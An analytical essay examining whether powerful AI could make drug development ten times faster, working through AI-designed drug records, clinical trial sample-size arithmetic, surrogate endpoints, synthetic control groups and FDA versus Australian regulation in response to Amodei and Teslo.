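If half the time in a research project goes to thinking and half to experiments, AI that made the thinking instantaneous would only double the project's speed. To make the project ten times as fast, AI would have to cut the total time by 90%, which would also require reducing the time spent on experiments.

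The same formula applies to the whole path from idea to patient. If that path takes 15 years, including four to find a preclinical candidate, instant discovery would cut the total to 11 years, making it about 1.4 times as fast. This calculation covers only latency, the time one treatment takes to reach patients. Throughput, the number of successful treatments that reach patients each year, could rise much more. If AI allowed companies to start ten times as many good programmes at once, each would still take as long, but after the initial wait ten times as many treatments might arrive every year. That would need ten times as many laboratories and trials.

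### Whether better AI could remove these limits

People who expect a very fast speed-up answer most of these objections by arguing that AI would not have to work within the limits of present-day laboratories. In their view, a sufficiently capable AI would choose more informative experiments and learn more from each one. It would also predict some results well enough to skip the experiment, invent instruments that measure things nobody can measure now, and run robotic laboratories day and night.

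Malina, who works on machine learning at a gene-therapy company, argues that biologists tolerate avoidable delays, such as waiting days for a supplier to quote a price. When a cell culture fails to grow, a scientist may need several rounds of tests, each taking days and ruling out only one possible cause. A laboratory with enough robots could test all the likely causes at once and finish after one round. More laboratory capacity can therefore let researchers run some experiments at the same time instead of one after another, but only if they can list the possibilities beforehand.

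Some biological delays can also be shortened. *E. coli*, which laboratories use to copy DNA, divides every 20 minutes, but a bacterium from a salt marsh in Georgia divides in under 10. McCarty suggests that scientists could save a day or two per experiment by switching to faster organisms like this one, or by finding ways to copy DNA without any organism. Cheaper materials would help too. The price of making DNA fell about 200-fold in 25 years but has not fallen since 2020.

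AI is already helping researchers avoid repeating old work. Malina describes a system from the nonprofit FutureHouse that checked 93 biology papers against the rest of the literature and found an average of 1.64 contradictions per paper that human experts agreed were real. No group of people could have done that on a large scale.

Robots are further behind. Insilico has used an automated laboratory to test how compounds affect ageing cells, and machines handle other repetitive tasks well. Kimmel says they still struggle with most biology because it takes constant small decisions and great dexterity. The bioengineer Sam Rodriques, whom McCarty quotes, spent six months finding out that one of his experiments kept failing because a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket. To find the cause, a robot would have needed to notice an unexpected oily film. Kimmel thinks superintelligence could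 make autonomous laboratories more realistic, but only if hardware also improves. According to Transformer, suitable machines will probably take years, if not decades.

An AI can't simulate a disease whose progression nobody has recorded in enough detail. Weather forecasting works because physicists can write equations for the atmosphere, but no such equations exist for the body. Better instruments would supply the measurements, but the AI would first have to design and build them, and then wait for the disease to run its course.

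The reply is therefore strongest for diseases with a simple cause. Sickle cell anaemia and cystic fibrosis each come from a fault in a single gene, and an infection comes from a single organism. Researchers can study these diseases largely in molecules and cells, where experiments are fast and AI is already good, so a tenfold speed-up seems quite possible. Heart disease, cancer and dementia involve many tissues over many years, and together they account for more than half of all deaths. A tenfold speed-up for these diseases would probably require early markers that reliably predict outcomes decades later. AI might help find such markers, but scientists would need data from long human studies to know that they work.

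### The record of AI-designed drugs

The most advanced test of AI in discovery is rentosertib, a pill from Insilico for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs for no known reason. Patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the scarring but don't reverse it. Insilico's software analysed genetic and other data from scarred tissue, along with published papers and patents, and ranked possible targets. It picked TNIK, a protein that drug developers had largely ignored for this disease. A second program then designed molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that the company took about 18 months to get from identifying the target to having a preclinical candidate.

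Companies test drugs in people in three phases. In Phase 1 they check safety and dose, usually in a few dozen people. In Phase 2 they look for signs that the drug works, and in Phase 3 they try to prove it in a larger group. Rentosertib passed Phase 1 in 78 healthy volunteers. Its Phase 2a trial, a small, early version of Phase 2, randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety, and side effects were about as common with the drug as with the placebo. A few patients had liver problems or diarrhoea, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*.

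The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. On average, it rose by 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo. That is encouraging, because lung function in this disease normally only gets worse. But each group had only about 18 people, so a few unusual patients could have changed the averages a lot, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether anyone lives longer. Several other drugs for the disease looked promising at this stage and then failed in later trials.

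Insilico Medicine gave the first dose in its Phase 3 trial of rentosertib in September 2026. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in about 320 patients, each treated for a year. The company's timetable puts results in December 2029 and approval in September 2030 (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). On this schedule, getting from the first Phase 3 dose to approval will take four years, more than twice as long as it took to find the target and design the molecule.

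No drug that AI discovered had won approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) by 18 November 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. It lists three that have reached Phase 3 or gone beyond it:

| Drug | Condition | Stage | What AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Pulmonary fibrosis | Phase 3 | Chose the target and designed the molecule |
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | FDA decision due in early 2027 | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds |
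| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Phase 3, results due in late 2028 or early 2029 | Optimised an antibody |

After 16 weeks on zasocitinib, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 to 13% on a placebo. If the FDA approves it, some people will call it the first AI-discovered drug, though Nimbus, the company that found it, does not. Its chemists combined machine learning with physics-based simulations to find a drug for an already known target. None of the three conditions is among the leading causes of death, so even three approvals would do little to reduce world mortality.

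The label "AI-discovered" is more misleading for Moderna's cancer vaccine, which Silicon Valley enthusiasts have cited as proof that AI is discovering cancer vaccines. Moderna makes each dose for an individual patient. It sequences the tumour's genes, and a machine-learning algorithm picks the mutations that the immune system seems most likely to recognise. Biologists have used this specialised kind of machine learning for years, and people came up with the idea of a personalised vaccine. Human trials followed years of laboratory work and began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

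Individual drugs are weak evidence of whether AI improves the odds in general. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* looked at the drugs that AI-focused biotech companies had put into trials. Between 80 and 90% of them got through Phase 1, well above the historical average, but about 40% got through Phase 2, which is close to the average. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports a similar pattern for small companies. Programmes that used AI had a 75% success rate in Phase 1, substantially better than comparable programmes without it, but the two groups had about the same success rate in Phase 2. Both samples were small.

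This result fits the division between thinking and data. Phase 1 largely tests whether the body absorbs the molecule and whether it is safe, and AI has plenty of chemistry data to learn from. Phase 2 is usually the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients, and success there depends on how well researchers understand the disease. But most of the programmes in the IQVIA analysis used AI to design molecules for targets that people had already chosen. One would not expect those programmes to do better in Phase 2, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI can pick better targets.

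An improvement would matter most in Phase 2. By the FDA's rough figures, 70% of drugs get through Phase 1 and 33% get through Phase 2. Raising the Phase 1 rate to 85% would increase the number of drugs that reach Phase 3 by about a fifth, while doubling the Phase 2 rate to 66% would double that number.

There have also been failures. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug got no further than an early trial. The software company Schrödinger stopped work on a drug in August 2025 after two patients died from the treatment, according to IntuitionLabs. Across the industry, Roland finds no change yet in success rates, and the average time to develop a drug in 2025 was as long as at any point in the past decade.

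The drugs with trial results all began with systems far less capable than the best models of 2026, let alone the powerful AI that Amodei has in mind. Nimbus, for example, identified zasocitinib in 2020. These results show that specialised AI can design good molecules faster, but not what a much more general system would do with the harder problem of understanding disease. If such a system picked a new target today and worked at Insilico's pace, it would have a preclinical candidate around the start of 2028, and the first evidence of whether the target was a good one would probably not arrive before 2029.

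## Why clinical trials take years and what AI changes

Finding a drug usually takes less time than clinical trials and approval. According to IQVIA, a company that runs trials and collects data on them, the time from the start of Phase 1 to regulatory approval was 8.9 years in 2024 and 10 years in 2025 (Applied Clinical Trials, *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success*, 2026). ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, cites an older average of 95 months for trials and 31 months for the laboratory and animal work before them.

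Only about 10% of drugs that enter Phase 1 trials win approval, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of ways to simulate the body. The review attributes about three quarters of development costs to drugs that fail.

For example, AI cut roughly three years from the discovery of rentosertib, Insilico's AI-designed lung drug, if discovery usually takes 4 to 5 years, as *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* says. But the first trial in people began in 2021, so human testing and review will have taken about nine years if the drug is approved in 2030 as planned.

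### Where the time goes

The length of a single trial is roughly

preparation + (patients ÷ patients recruited per month) + follow-up of the last patient + analysis.

On Insilico's timetable, the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib will take 39 months from the first dose to the results, although each patient is treated for only 12 months. Most of the other 27 months will presumably be spent finding patients, because the disease is rare. Dattani and Trefethen give 20 cases per 100,000 people as a typical figure for rare diseases. At that rate, a city of a million people would have 200 patients, and some of them would be too ill or unwilling to take part.

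Recruitment is slow for common diseases too. The average time to enrol a trial's patients rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials. Hospital staff have to find people who meet long lists of eligibility criteria, on top of their ordinary work.

Dosing in Phase 1 takes time because doctors often give a low dose to a few volunteers and watch for side effects before giving a higher dose to the next group. Treating all the groups at once would expose some volunteers to higher doses before doctors had seen the effects of lower ones.

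Companies also take time between trials to study the results, raise money and prepare the next phase. IQVIA's *Global Trends in R&D 2025* (2025) puts these gaps at a total of 17 months per programme, down from 32 months in 2022. They grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026).

AI could plausibly shorten much of this process. It can search medical records for suitable patients, choose hospitals that are likely to recruit well, and draft paperwork. A guest on John Collison's podcast *Cheeky Pint* said that the AI model Claude took five minutes to write a report on a trial's results that normally takes about nine weeks, and that a person then spent a few days checking it.

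On a generous estimate, AI would eliminate the gaps, now about 20 months, and halve enrolment time in each of three trials, saving about another 24 months. A ten-year programme would then take a little over six years. Much of the remaining time would be spent giving patients the drug and waiting to see what happens to them.

### How many patients a trial needs

Patients vary, and some do well or badly by chance, so a trial has to be large enough for the drug's effect to stand out. Suppose that a disease causes a heart attack in 10% of untreated patients over three years. Half the participants get the drug and half a placebo. The number needed in each group is approximately

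*n* = 10.5 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ is the share of the placebo group who have a heart attack and *p*₂ is the share of the treated group. The 10.5 comes from two conventional choices. The trial should have a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, and only a 5% chance of appearing to find a difference if the drug does nothing.

The formula divides by the square of the difference between the groups, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. The table assumes that hospitals together recruit 100 patients a month.

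| Heart attacks the drug prevents | Patients needed, both groups | Months to recruit | Months until the last patient finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five | 8,600 | 86 | 122 |
| Half | 1,160 | 12 | 48 |
| Nine in ten | 260 | 3 | 39 |

A trial of an excellent drug is 33 times smaller than a trial of a weak one and about three times faster. Almost all of the time saved is in recruitment, because a better drug doesn't shorten the three years of follow-up.

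Researchers can save some of that time by enrolling more patients. If heart attacks happen at a steady rate and the drug protects people from the first day, following 1,700 patients for six months would test the excellent drug about as reliably as following 260 for three years. Recruiting the 1,700 would take 17 months, so the whole trial would last 23 months instead of 39.

AI could also shorten trials by predicting who is most at risk, so that researchers could enroll those people. If the participants were three times as likely to have a heart attack, the same number of heart attacks would occur in about one year instead of three. But doctors would know less about how well the drug works in people at lower risk.

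Neither method helps when a disease develops slowly. In a trial of a pill that healthy people take at 55 to prevent dementia at 75, almost nobody in either group would have dementia after six months, so researchers would learn very little even with a million participants. Likewise, if a side effect appears only after two years of treatment, somebody has to take the drug for two years before anyone can see it.

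### Amodei and Teslo on better drugs

Amodei thinks trials are slow mainly because most drugs are not very good. The average cancer drug, he writes, extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to work out whether it is worth taking. Drugs that work very well get through much faster. He expects powerful AI to produce more of them. He suggests each drug would take about a year from start to finish, with many drugs in trials at once and a few attempts at each problem.

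In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), the biologist Ruxandra Teslo objects that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. A company might be almost certain that its drug works and still have to recruit a thousand people, ship vials to hospitals in several states, and wait for the results.

Teslo was responding to a 2026 interview in which she says Amodei claimed trials would take one year. In the transcript, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, supposes a year, and Amodei says only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". But the one-year figure does appear in Amodei's 2024 essay, so the criticism still addresses something he wrote.

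Her main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, mostly in women after menopause. It can be deadly, as about a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year. Researchers can reproduce the disease well in rats by removing their ovaries, and drugs that strengthen the rats' bones usually work in women. As a result, 83.7% of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% across all diseases.

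Osteoporosis trials are slow even though they are among the most likely to succeed. They typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years, and cost between $500 million and $1 billion. They need to be this large and long because few women, even those at high risk, break a bone in any given year, and because falls and age, as well as bone strength, affect how many do. Teslo says that only two drugs for the disease remain in late-stage development.

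A good animal model thus raised the odds of success without shortening the trials. This is strong evidence for her distinction, though trial costs may not be the only reason for the shortage of new drugs. Osteoporosis already has fairly effective treatments, and a new drug has to improve on them.

The example is weaker against Amodei's claim about very effective drugs, because trial size depends on a third variable, effect size, which AI might change. Suppose that 4% of women break a bone during a three-year trial and a new drug lowers this to 3%. The formula gives 14,000 participants, in the range of the real trials. A drug that prevented nine in ten fractures would need only about 700, or 4,300 if researchers wanted an answer within six months and the drug worked at once. Osteoporosis drugs are likely to succeed, but they prevent only a modest share of fractures, which are already uncommon.

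Teslo also argues that AI systems need data from human trials to get much better at developing drugs. Today's systems learn mainly from cells and animals, which are imperfect guides to people. Researchers learn how a drug behaves in the body from small early trials, while large Phase 3 trials mostly confirm what they already suspect. Human data can become available only as fast as trials are run.

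Slow trials also affect which drugs companies try to make. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research, which found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private investment than solid tumours. Regulators accept early signs of benefit in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but in only about half for solid tumours. The study estimated that getting a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways, so trial length may not explain the whole gap. If the pattern holds for other diseases, though, companies with very capable AI would still favour diseases whose treatments can be tested quickly and neglect prevention of heart disease and dementia, which kill far more people.

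### Whether much stronger AI escapes the argument

A reader commenting on the essay on the website of its publisher, Asimov Press, thinks Teslo has the wrong kind of AI in mind. The reader argues that her points hold for present-day tools that suggest molecules, but that Amodei is describing AI at least as capable as the best scientists. Such an AI would need no more data than human researchers do, and could invent faster ways to get it, such as accurate simulations or organs grown from a patient's own cells in the lab. If it could test drugs 100 times faster than a trial, with 99% confidence that the results would apply to people, human trials might last only a couple of years.

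Somebody in the same discussion said that John von Neumann, one of the twentieth century's greatest mathematicians, would have been no better at discovering drugs than a middling pharmaceutical scientist. The first reader pointed out that von Neumann helped invent the digital computer, which drug researchers have used ever since. A very intelligent AI system might also improve medicine indirectly.

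This is a fair reply to the claim that AI can't change trials at all, but other people would need a reason to believe the 99% figure. The obvious one is a record of correct predictions. To be 95% confident that a system is right at least 99% of the time, they would need to see about 300 predictions in a row without an error. The AI could be tested on thousands of old trials, as long as it had never seen the results. But a good record on old drugs would be weaker evidence about a drug that works in a completely new way, and a large fall in mortality probably requires such drugs.

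The reader also imagines a chronic disease in which every patient is healthy a few months after treatment, by every available measure. Few people would then insist on a 15-year study. Teslo accepts a version of this, noting that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. So Amodei's one year looks possible for drugs that visibly reverse an existing illness. It doesn't look possible for drugs that prevent illness decades later, least of all for drugs against ageing, unless researchers can find something to measure in the meantime.

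### The trials of 2020

The COVID-19 vaccines are close to a natural experiment in instant discovery. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The remaining steps took another 11 months, and regulators authorised the vaccine in December.

Amodei says the mRNA vaccines took nine months, about the time from the first volunteer's injection in March to the emergency authorisations in December. He thinks two months would have been enough. The United States did not grant full approval until August 2021.

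Pfizer and BioNTech started the main trial of their vaccine in late July 2020 and recruited about 43,000 people. By mid-November, 170 had fallen ill with COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, for an efficacy of about 95%. A much smaller trial would have detected an effect that large, but it would have taken longer to record enough infections. With so many participants in the middle of a pandemic, the companies had enough within four months. Recruiting more people shortened the trial, as in the heart attack example.

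The companies also overlapped the phases of testing, and started making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked, because governments had agreed to carry much of the financial risk. Scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew which protein to target. The vaccines began to protect people within weeks, and the illness appears within days of infection. Even large trials could not reveal a rare inflammation of the heart, mostly in young men, that doctors noticed only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

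The British RECOVERY trial was even quicker, although the benefit it found was modest overall. Its Oxford researchers went from a draft plan to the first patient in nine days in March 2020. In June they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades, reduced deaths among people in hospital with COVID-19. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the 2,104 patients assigned to the drug had died, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received only usual care. Among patients on ventilators, the drug prevented roughly three in ten deaths.

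Dexamethasone saved only about 3 in every 100 hospitalised Covid patients overall, yet researchers were able to show this in three months, which counts against the idea that trials are slow because drugs barely work. The trial was fast because 176 hospitals recruited patients for it. Staff filled in short forms, almost any patient with the disease could join, and researchers tested several drugs against one shared control group. They measured deaths within four weeks. They could also skip the early phases because dexamethasone was an old drug with well-known side effects.

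None of this organisation depended on AI, and most of it could work for other diseases. A heart disease trial run like RECOVERY would recruit faster and cost much less per patient. It would not produce a result in three months, because most people with heart disease don't have a heart attack in that time.

### Surrogate endpoints

A trial's endpoint is the outcome it measures, such as death or a fracture. Researchers who want to avoid a long wait usually measure a surrogate endpoint, an earlier sign they accept in place of that outcome, such as blood pressure instead of strokes.

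A good surrogate must do more than correlate with the disease. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed that all of a treatment's effect on the real outcome should pass through the surrogate, a condition that is almost never met. Researchers now usually ask whether, across many randomised trials, the drugs that improve the surrogate most also improve the outcome most.

The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025), a series of essays from an American think tank, describes several successes and failures:

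| Surrogate | Real outcome | Did it predict the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Stroke | Yes; regulators accept it as proof of benefit |
| Time until the cancer grows, in advanced colorectal cancer | Survival | Yes, very well |
| Time until the cancer grows, in breast cancer | Survival | Poorly; regulators withdrew bevacizumab for this use after later studies showed no effect on survival |
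| Amyloid plaques in the brain | Mental decline in Alzheimer's disease | Not reliably; aducanumab cleared plaques, won approval in 2021 and later left the market |

The same measurement works in one cancer and fails in another, so researchers have to check each use separately, and often they haven't. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, researchers had published no analysis combining trials to test whether changes in the surrogate predicted benefits to patients. Only 3 of the other 15 had a consistently strong link to those benefits.

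A recent FDA decision changes Teslo's osteoporosis example. On 19 December 2025 the FDA (2025) accepted hip bone density as a surrogate for fractures in Phase 3 trials for women past menopause. The Institute for Progress' case study in *Proxy Praxis* estimates that trials could now need only 500 to 1,000 patients and cost less than $100 million. It also expects them to take under 18 months, but the FDA accepted the change in density after 24 months as the measure. The new trials will be at least ten times smaller, but they will still have to follow patients for two years, compared with two to five years before.

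Getting that far took 12 years, although doctors had been measuring bone density since the 1980s and the trials that could settle the question had already taken place. A group of academics called SABRE gathered records of more than 150,000 participants in 50 trials. Their total budget was about $2 million, and they spent most of their time finding out which company owned each dataset and negotiating for access. For fractures of the spine and elsewhere, differences in how much the drugs raised at least one measure of bone density accounted for about two thirds of the differences in how many fractures they prevented (R² above 0.65).

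The group has since tested the 24-month measure in another way, using repeated random samples of trial data. *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate* (Dufault, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the measure can replace fractures as the outcome in future trials.

Fluoride shows what could still go wrong. It makes bones denser, but in a major trial it didn't prevent fractures, because it changes the chemistry of bone and makes it brittle. The Institute for Progress considers fluoride an exception, since nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that build or break down bone, and thinks modern animal tests would catch the problem. That may be right, but an AI searching for completely new kinds of drugs would produce more exceptions.

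The other drug, Merck's odanacatib, met its goals for effectiveness. Merck abandoned it after a 12-year programme with more than 16,000 women because it appeared to raise the risk of stroke. A small trial would probably have missed that. If a drug raised the risk from 1% to 1.4%, the expected number of strokes in a trial with 8,000 women in each group would be 80 on the placebo and 112 on the drug, which is enough to cause alarm. With 500 in each group, the expected numbers would be 5 and 7. Researchers can use a surrogate to learn early that a drug does what they hoped, but not to detect harm elsewhere in the body.

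AI should be good at finding new candidate surrogates in large medical datasets, and it might have spared SABRE some years of work if companies had handed over their records. Validating a surrogate is harder for diseases that have no good treatment, because researchers need to compare drugs that produced a benefit with drugs that didn't to learn whether a marker predicts benefit. No drug has yet prevented Alzheimer's disease, so researchers can't make that comparison, and the first successful trial will have to wait for the real outcome or rely on a marker that might be wrong. The Institute for Progress thinks qualifying a truly new marker could take decades under the present system.

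### Simulated patients and synthetic control groups

A more ambitious idea is to replace some or all of the patients with a computer model. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes, built at the universities of Virginia and Padua, as a substitute for animal tests of software that controls insulin pumps, though not for human trials. The software later worked in people. But diabetes is unusually easy to simulate, because researchers can measure blood sugar every few minutes and have good equations for how it responds to food and insulin.

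In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, Wendy Netter Epstein and Sarfaraz Niazi sensibly suggest deciding whether a trial is necessary by asking what remains uncertain and whether anything short of a trial could settle it. For a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological drug, laboratory comparisons can be so detailed that testing it in more patients adds little. For the first drug to act on a new target in Alzheimer's disease, nobody knows whether acting on that target helps patients, so a trial is still needed even if an AI model predicts with high confidence that it will.

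Synthetic control groups replace only the patients who would have received a placebo. Researchers give everyone in the trial the new drug and compare them with the records of similar patients who did not take it. This can halve the number of people to recruit, which matters a lot for rare diseases, but it shortens the trial by much less. In the heart attack example, a trial of the drug that prevents half of heart attacks would need 580 patients instead of 1,160 and take 42 months instead of 48.

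Comparing a drug's patients with historical records can give the right answer. Blinatumomab, a leukaemia drug, looked better than older treatments in such a comparison, and a randomised trial later confirmed the advantage. Median survival was 7.7 months on blinatumomab and 4.0 months on chemotherapy.

Comparing treated and untreated patients using medical records can give badly wrong answers, because the two groups may differ in ways the records leave out. In August 2020 the FDA authorised blood plasma from people who had recovered from COVID-19, based largely on data from tens of thousands of treated patients with no randomised control group. Patients who got plasma earlier, or plasma with more antibodies, had died less often. RECOVERY then randomly assigned more than 11,000 patients to plasma or usual care, and 24% died in each group. The large number of patients in the earlier data didn't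 correct the mistake, and a more intelligent analyst could not have been sure of correcting it either if the records lacked the relevant facts.

A safer use of the same technology keeps a real placebo group but makes it smaller. An AI predicts how each participant would fare without the drug, and statisticians subtract that prediction from the actual outcome, which removes some of the random variation. If the correlation between prediction and outcome is *r*, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction of about *r*². A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by a quarter, and 0.7 reduces it by about half. Poor predictions do little harm because random assignment still keeps the comparison fair.

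### Latency and throughput

If discovery takes 5 of the 12.5 years between idea and patients, AI that made it instantaneous would still leave 7.5 years, making the whole path only 1.67 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, trials and approval would have to fit into 15 months, which is close to the one year that Amodei suggests. His forecast therefore depends heavily on his optimism about trials. If trials and approval still took 7.5 years, only the drugs that AI found in its first two and a half years would reach patients within ten.

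Long trials also limit how often researchers can learn from their mistakes. Some failures appear only when a treatment is tested in patients. A team that needs three attempts at a disease would take over 20 years if each attempt took 7.5 years, or about three years if each took one.

The number of successful treatments that arrive each year has no such ceiling. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute, which expects 70 to 80 a year for the next five years. Suppose powerful AI immediately allowed companies to start ten times as many successful programmes, each taking 7.5 years.

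| Years after AI arrives | New drugs a year | Total so far | Total without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79 | 395 | 395 |
| 10 | 790 | 2,570 | 790 |
| 20 | 790 | 10,470 | 1,580 |

Patients would notice no difference for the first seven and a half years, but the effect after that would be very large, so whether AI seems to transform medicine depends largely on how far ahead one looks.

Higher success rates would supply part of the increase. With the FDA's rough success rates for the first two phases and Teslo's average for the third, 23 of every 100 drugs entering Phase 1 reach Phase 3 and 13 succeed. If AI raised the rate to 90% in every phase, 81 would reach Phase 3 and 73 would succeed, more than five times as many. No one has observed an improvement like this yet. The 40% success rate of AI-discovered drugs in Phase 2 comes from four successes in ten trials, according to *The Omics‐Driven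 Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. A sample that small is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%.

Better drugs would also increase the number of Phase 3 trials, the largest kind, from 23 to 81. Hospitals that already struggle to recruit would need more staff and more volunteers. If the drugs had much larger effects, each trial could be much smaller, and the total number of patients might even fall. But if the improvements were only modest, a shortage of trial capacity would soon cause delays.

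Long trials do little to reduce the harm from delaying AI. If every drug takes 7.5 years to test, a one-year delay in AI still delays each drug by a year, and the resulting deaths just occur further in the future. A limit on the number of trials can reduce the harm, at least if the limit rises over time for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose there are always more good drug candidates than places in trials, and governments double the number of places over ten years. A one-year delay in AI would lose one year of testing at the original capacity, which the doubled system could later do in six months. In the long run, the delay would set medicine back by half a year.

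## Drug regulation and how far it can be sped up

Regulators decide when a company may start testing a drug in people, what evidence the company has to produce, and when doctors may prescribe the drug. These decisions take a little over a year, while producing the evidence takes most of a decade. Speeding up regulation can therefore mean making the decisions faster or requiring evidence that takes less time to produce.

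### How much of the time belongs to regulators

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei writes that drugs typically take 7 to 8 years to get through the regulatory pipeline, both at the FDA and at the European Medicines Agency (EMA). American data support this figure if the pipeline includes clinical trials. *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times* (Wong, Mooghali and colleagues, 2023) traced 340 drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2022, starting from each company's application to begin human testing. The median time to approval was 7.0 years for drugs in at least one of the FDA's programmes for faster development and 8.3 years for other drugs. Companies spent 6.0 and 7.2 years of that time, respectively, before applying for approval, and the FDA's review took about a year.

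Amodei's figure is, if anything, a little low, since other estimates are longer. For 2011 to 2020, *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives 10.5 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval, including 1.3 years for the regulatory process.

Reviews in Europe take slightly longer. According to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, the average time from the start of an evaluation to the final decision was 421 days. EMA has at most 210 days for its assessment, not counting the time companies take to answer its questions, and the European Commission then has 67 days to decide. If both used their full allowance, companies' answers took the other 144 days. Reviews on EMA's accelerated track took 209 days in all. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported a comparison of six regulators in which median times ranged from 290 days in Japan to 444 in Switzerland.

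American reviews used to be much slower. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* gives a median of 26.6 months before late 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. From 2012 to 2022 the median was 9.9 months. It has since risen to 11.7 months for the new drugs of 2024, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*.

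There is little time left to save in FDA review. If the FDA approved every ordinary drug on the day the application arrived, the path from first human test to approval would shrink from 8.3 years to 7.2, a speed-up of about 15%. Any larger speed-up has to come from the clinical trials that produce the evidence.

It's hard to know how much of that evidence companies would gather if the FDA didn't require it. Doctors and insurers also want to know whether a drug works. The RECOVERY researchers, for example, tested dexamethasone even though doctors were already free to prescribe it. Abolishing the FDA would therefore not eliminate the seven years, though it would presumably shorten them.

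### Starting a trial in Australia and the United States

An American company needs permission from the FDA and from a hospital or independent ethics committee before it gives a new drug to anyone. In Australia, the ethics committee does the scientific review for most early trials, and the company then only has to notify the regulator, which can still inspect or stop a trial.

Teslo recommends the Australian system for most first tests of conventional drugs, with exceptions for riskier ones such as new gene therapies. She says Australian sites can start giving drugs to patients about twice as fast as American ones. Her evidence is informal interviews with industry leaders, but the US health department (HHS) has since published supporting figures in *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), its plan to win early trials back from other countries.

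| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator's part | FDA can object within 30 days | Receives a notification |
| Time for official clearance | 30 days | 21 to 28 days |
| Other steps before the first patient | Ethics review and hospital contracts can add up to 13 months | Trials can begin within 70 days of the final plan |

Official clearance takes almost the same time in both countries, so the requirement for permission can't be the direct cause of the gap, though it may be an indirect one. American companies take an average of 380 days from asking the FDA for a preliminary meeting to submitting their application, compared with 220 days in China, according to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026). HHS blames much of this on vague requirements. Companies that don't know what the FDA wants run unnecessary studies to be safe. Some submit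 more than six months of data on the drug's stability for a trial that won't last that long.

Copying Australia without fixing hospital contracts would save less time than Teslo hopes. If everything went well, an American drug might reach its first volunteers a year earlier. A year is a small part of one drug's development, but a team that needs several attempts at a disease would save a year on each attempt.

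A fair comparison would also count injuries to volunteers in the two systems. Permission in advance does not guarantee safety. In 2006 British regulators allowed the first human trial of an antibody called TGN1412, which had seemed harmless in monkeys at far higher doses. All six men who received it suffered organ failure.

### What Amodei and OpenAI propose

Amodei argues that regulators demand many stages of testing because most drugs have failed or turned out to be unsafe, and that this pessimism will be out of date if AI produces much better drugs. He wants agencies to decide now what proof they would need before they accepted AI methods in place of slow experiments, so that companies could use the methods as soon as they work. His list covers

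- predicting how a drug moves through the body and what it does there
- predicting toxicity, so that companies need not test every drug in several animal species
- choosing doses more accurately, so that trials can test fewer of them
- synthetic control groups
- biological markers and surrogate endpoints, especially for ageing and diseases of the brain.

He also wants "more radical and flexible mechanisms for accelerated approval" for drugs that turn out to work extremely well.

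The first three reforms would save months, mostly before or early in human testing. Synthetic control groups would reduce the number of patients a trial needs more than the time it takes. Surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval could save years, but mistakes with them would do the most harm, since a marker can improve without patients getting better. Amodei says he doesn't want "a crop of snake-oil drugs", but he doesn't estimate how many more bad drugs his reforms would let through.

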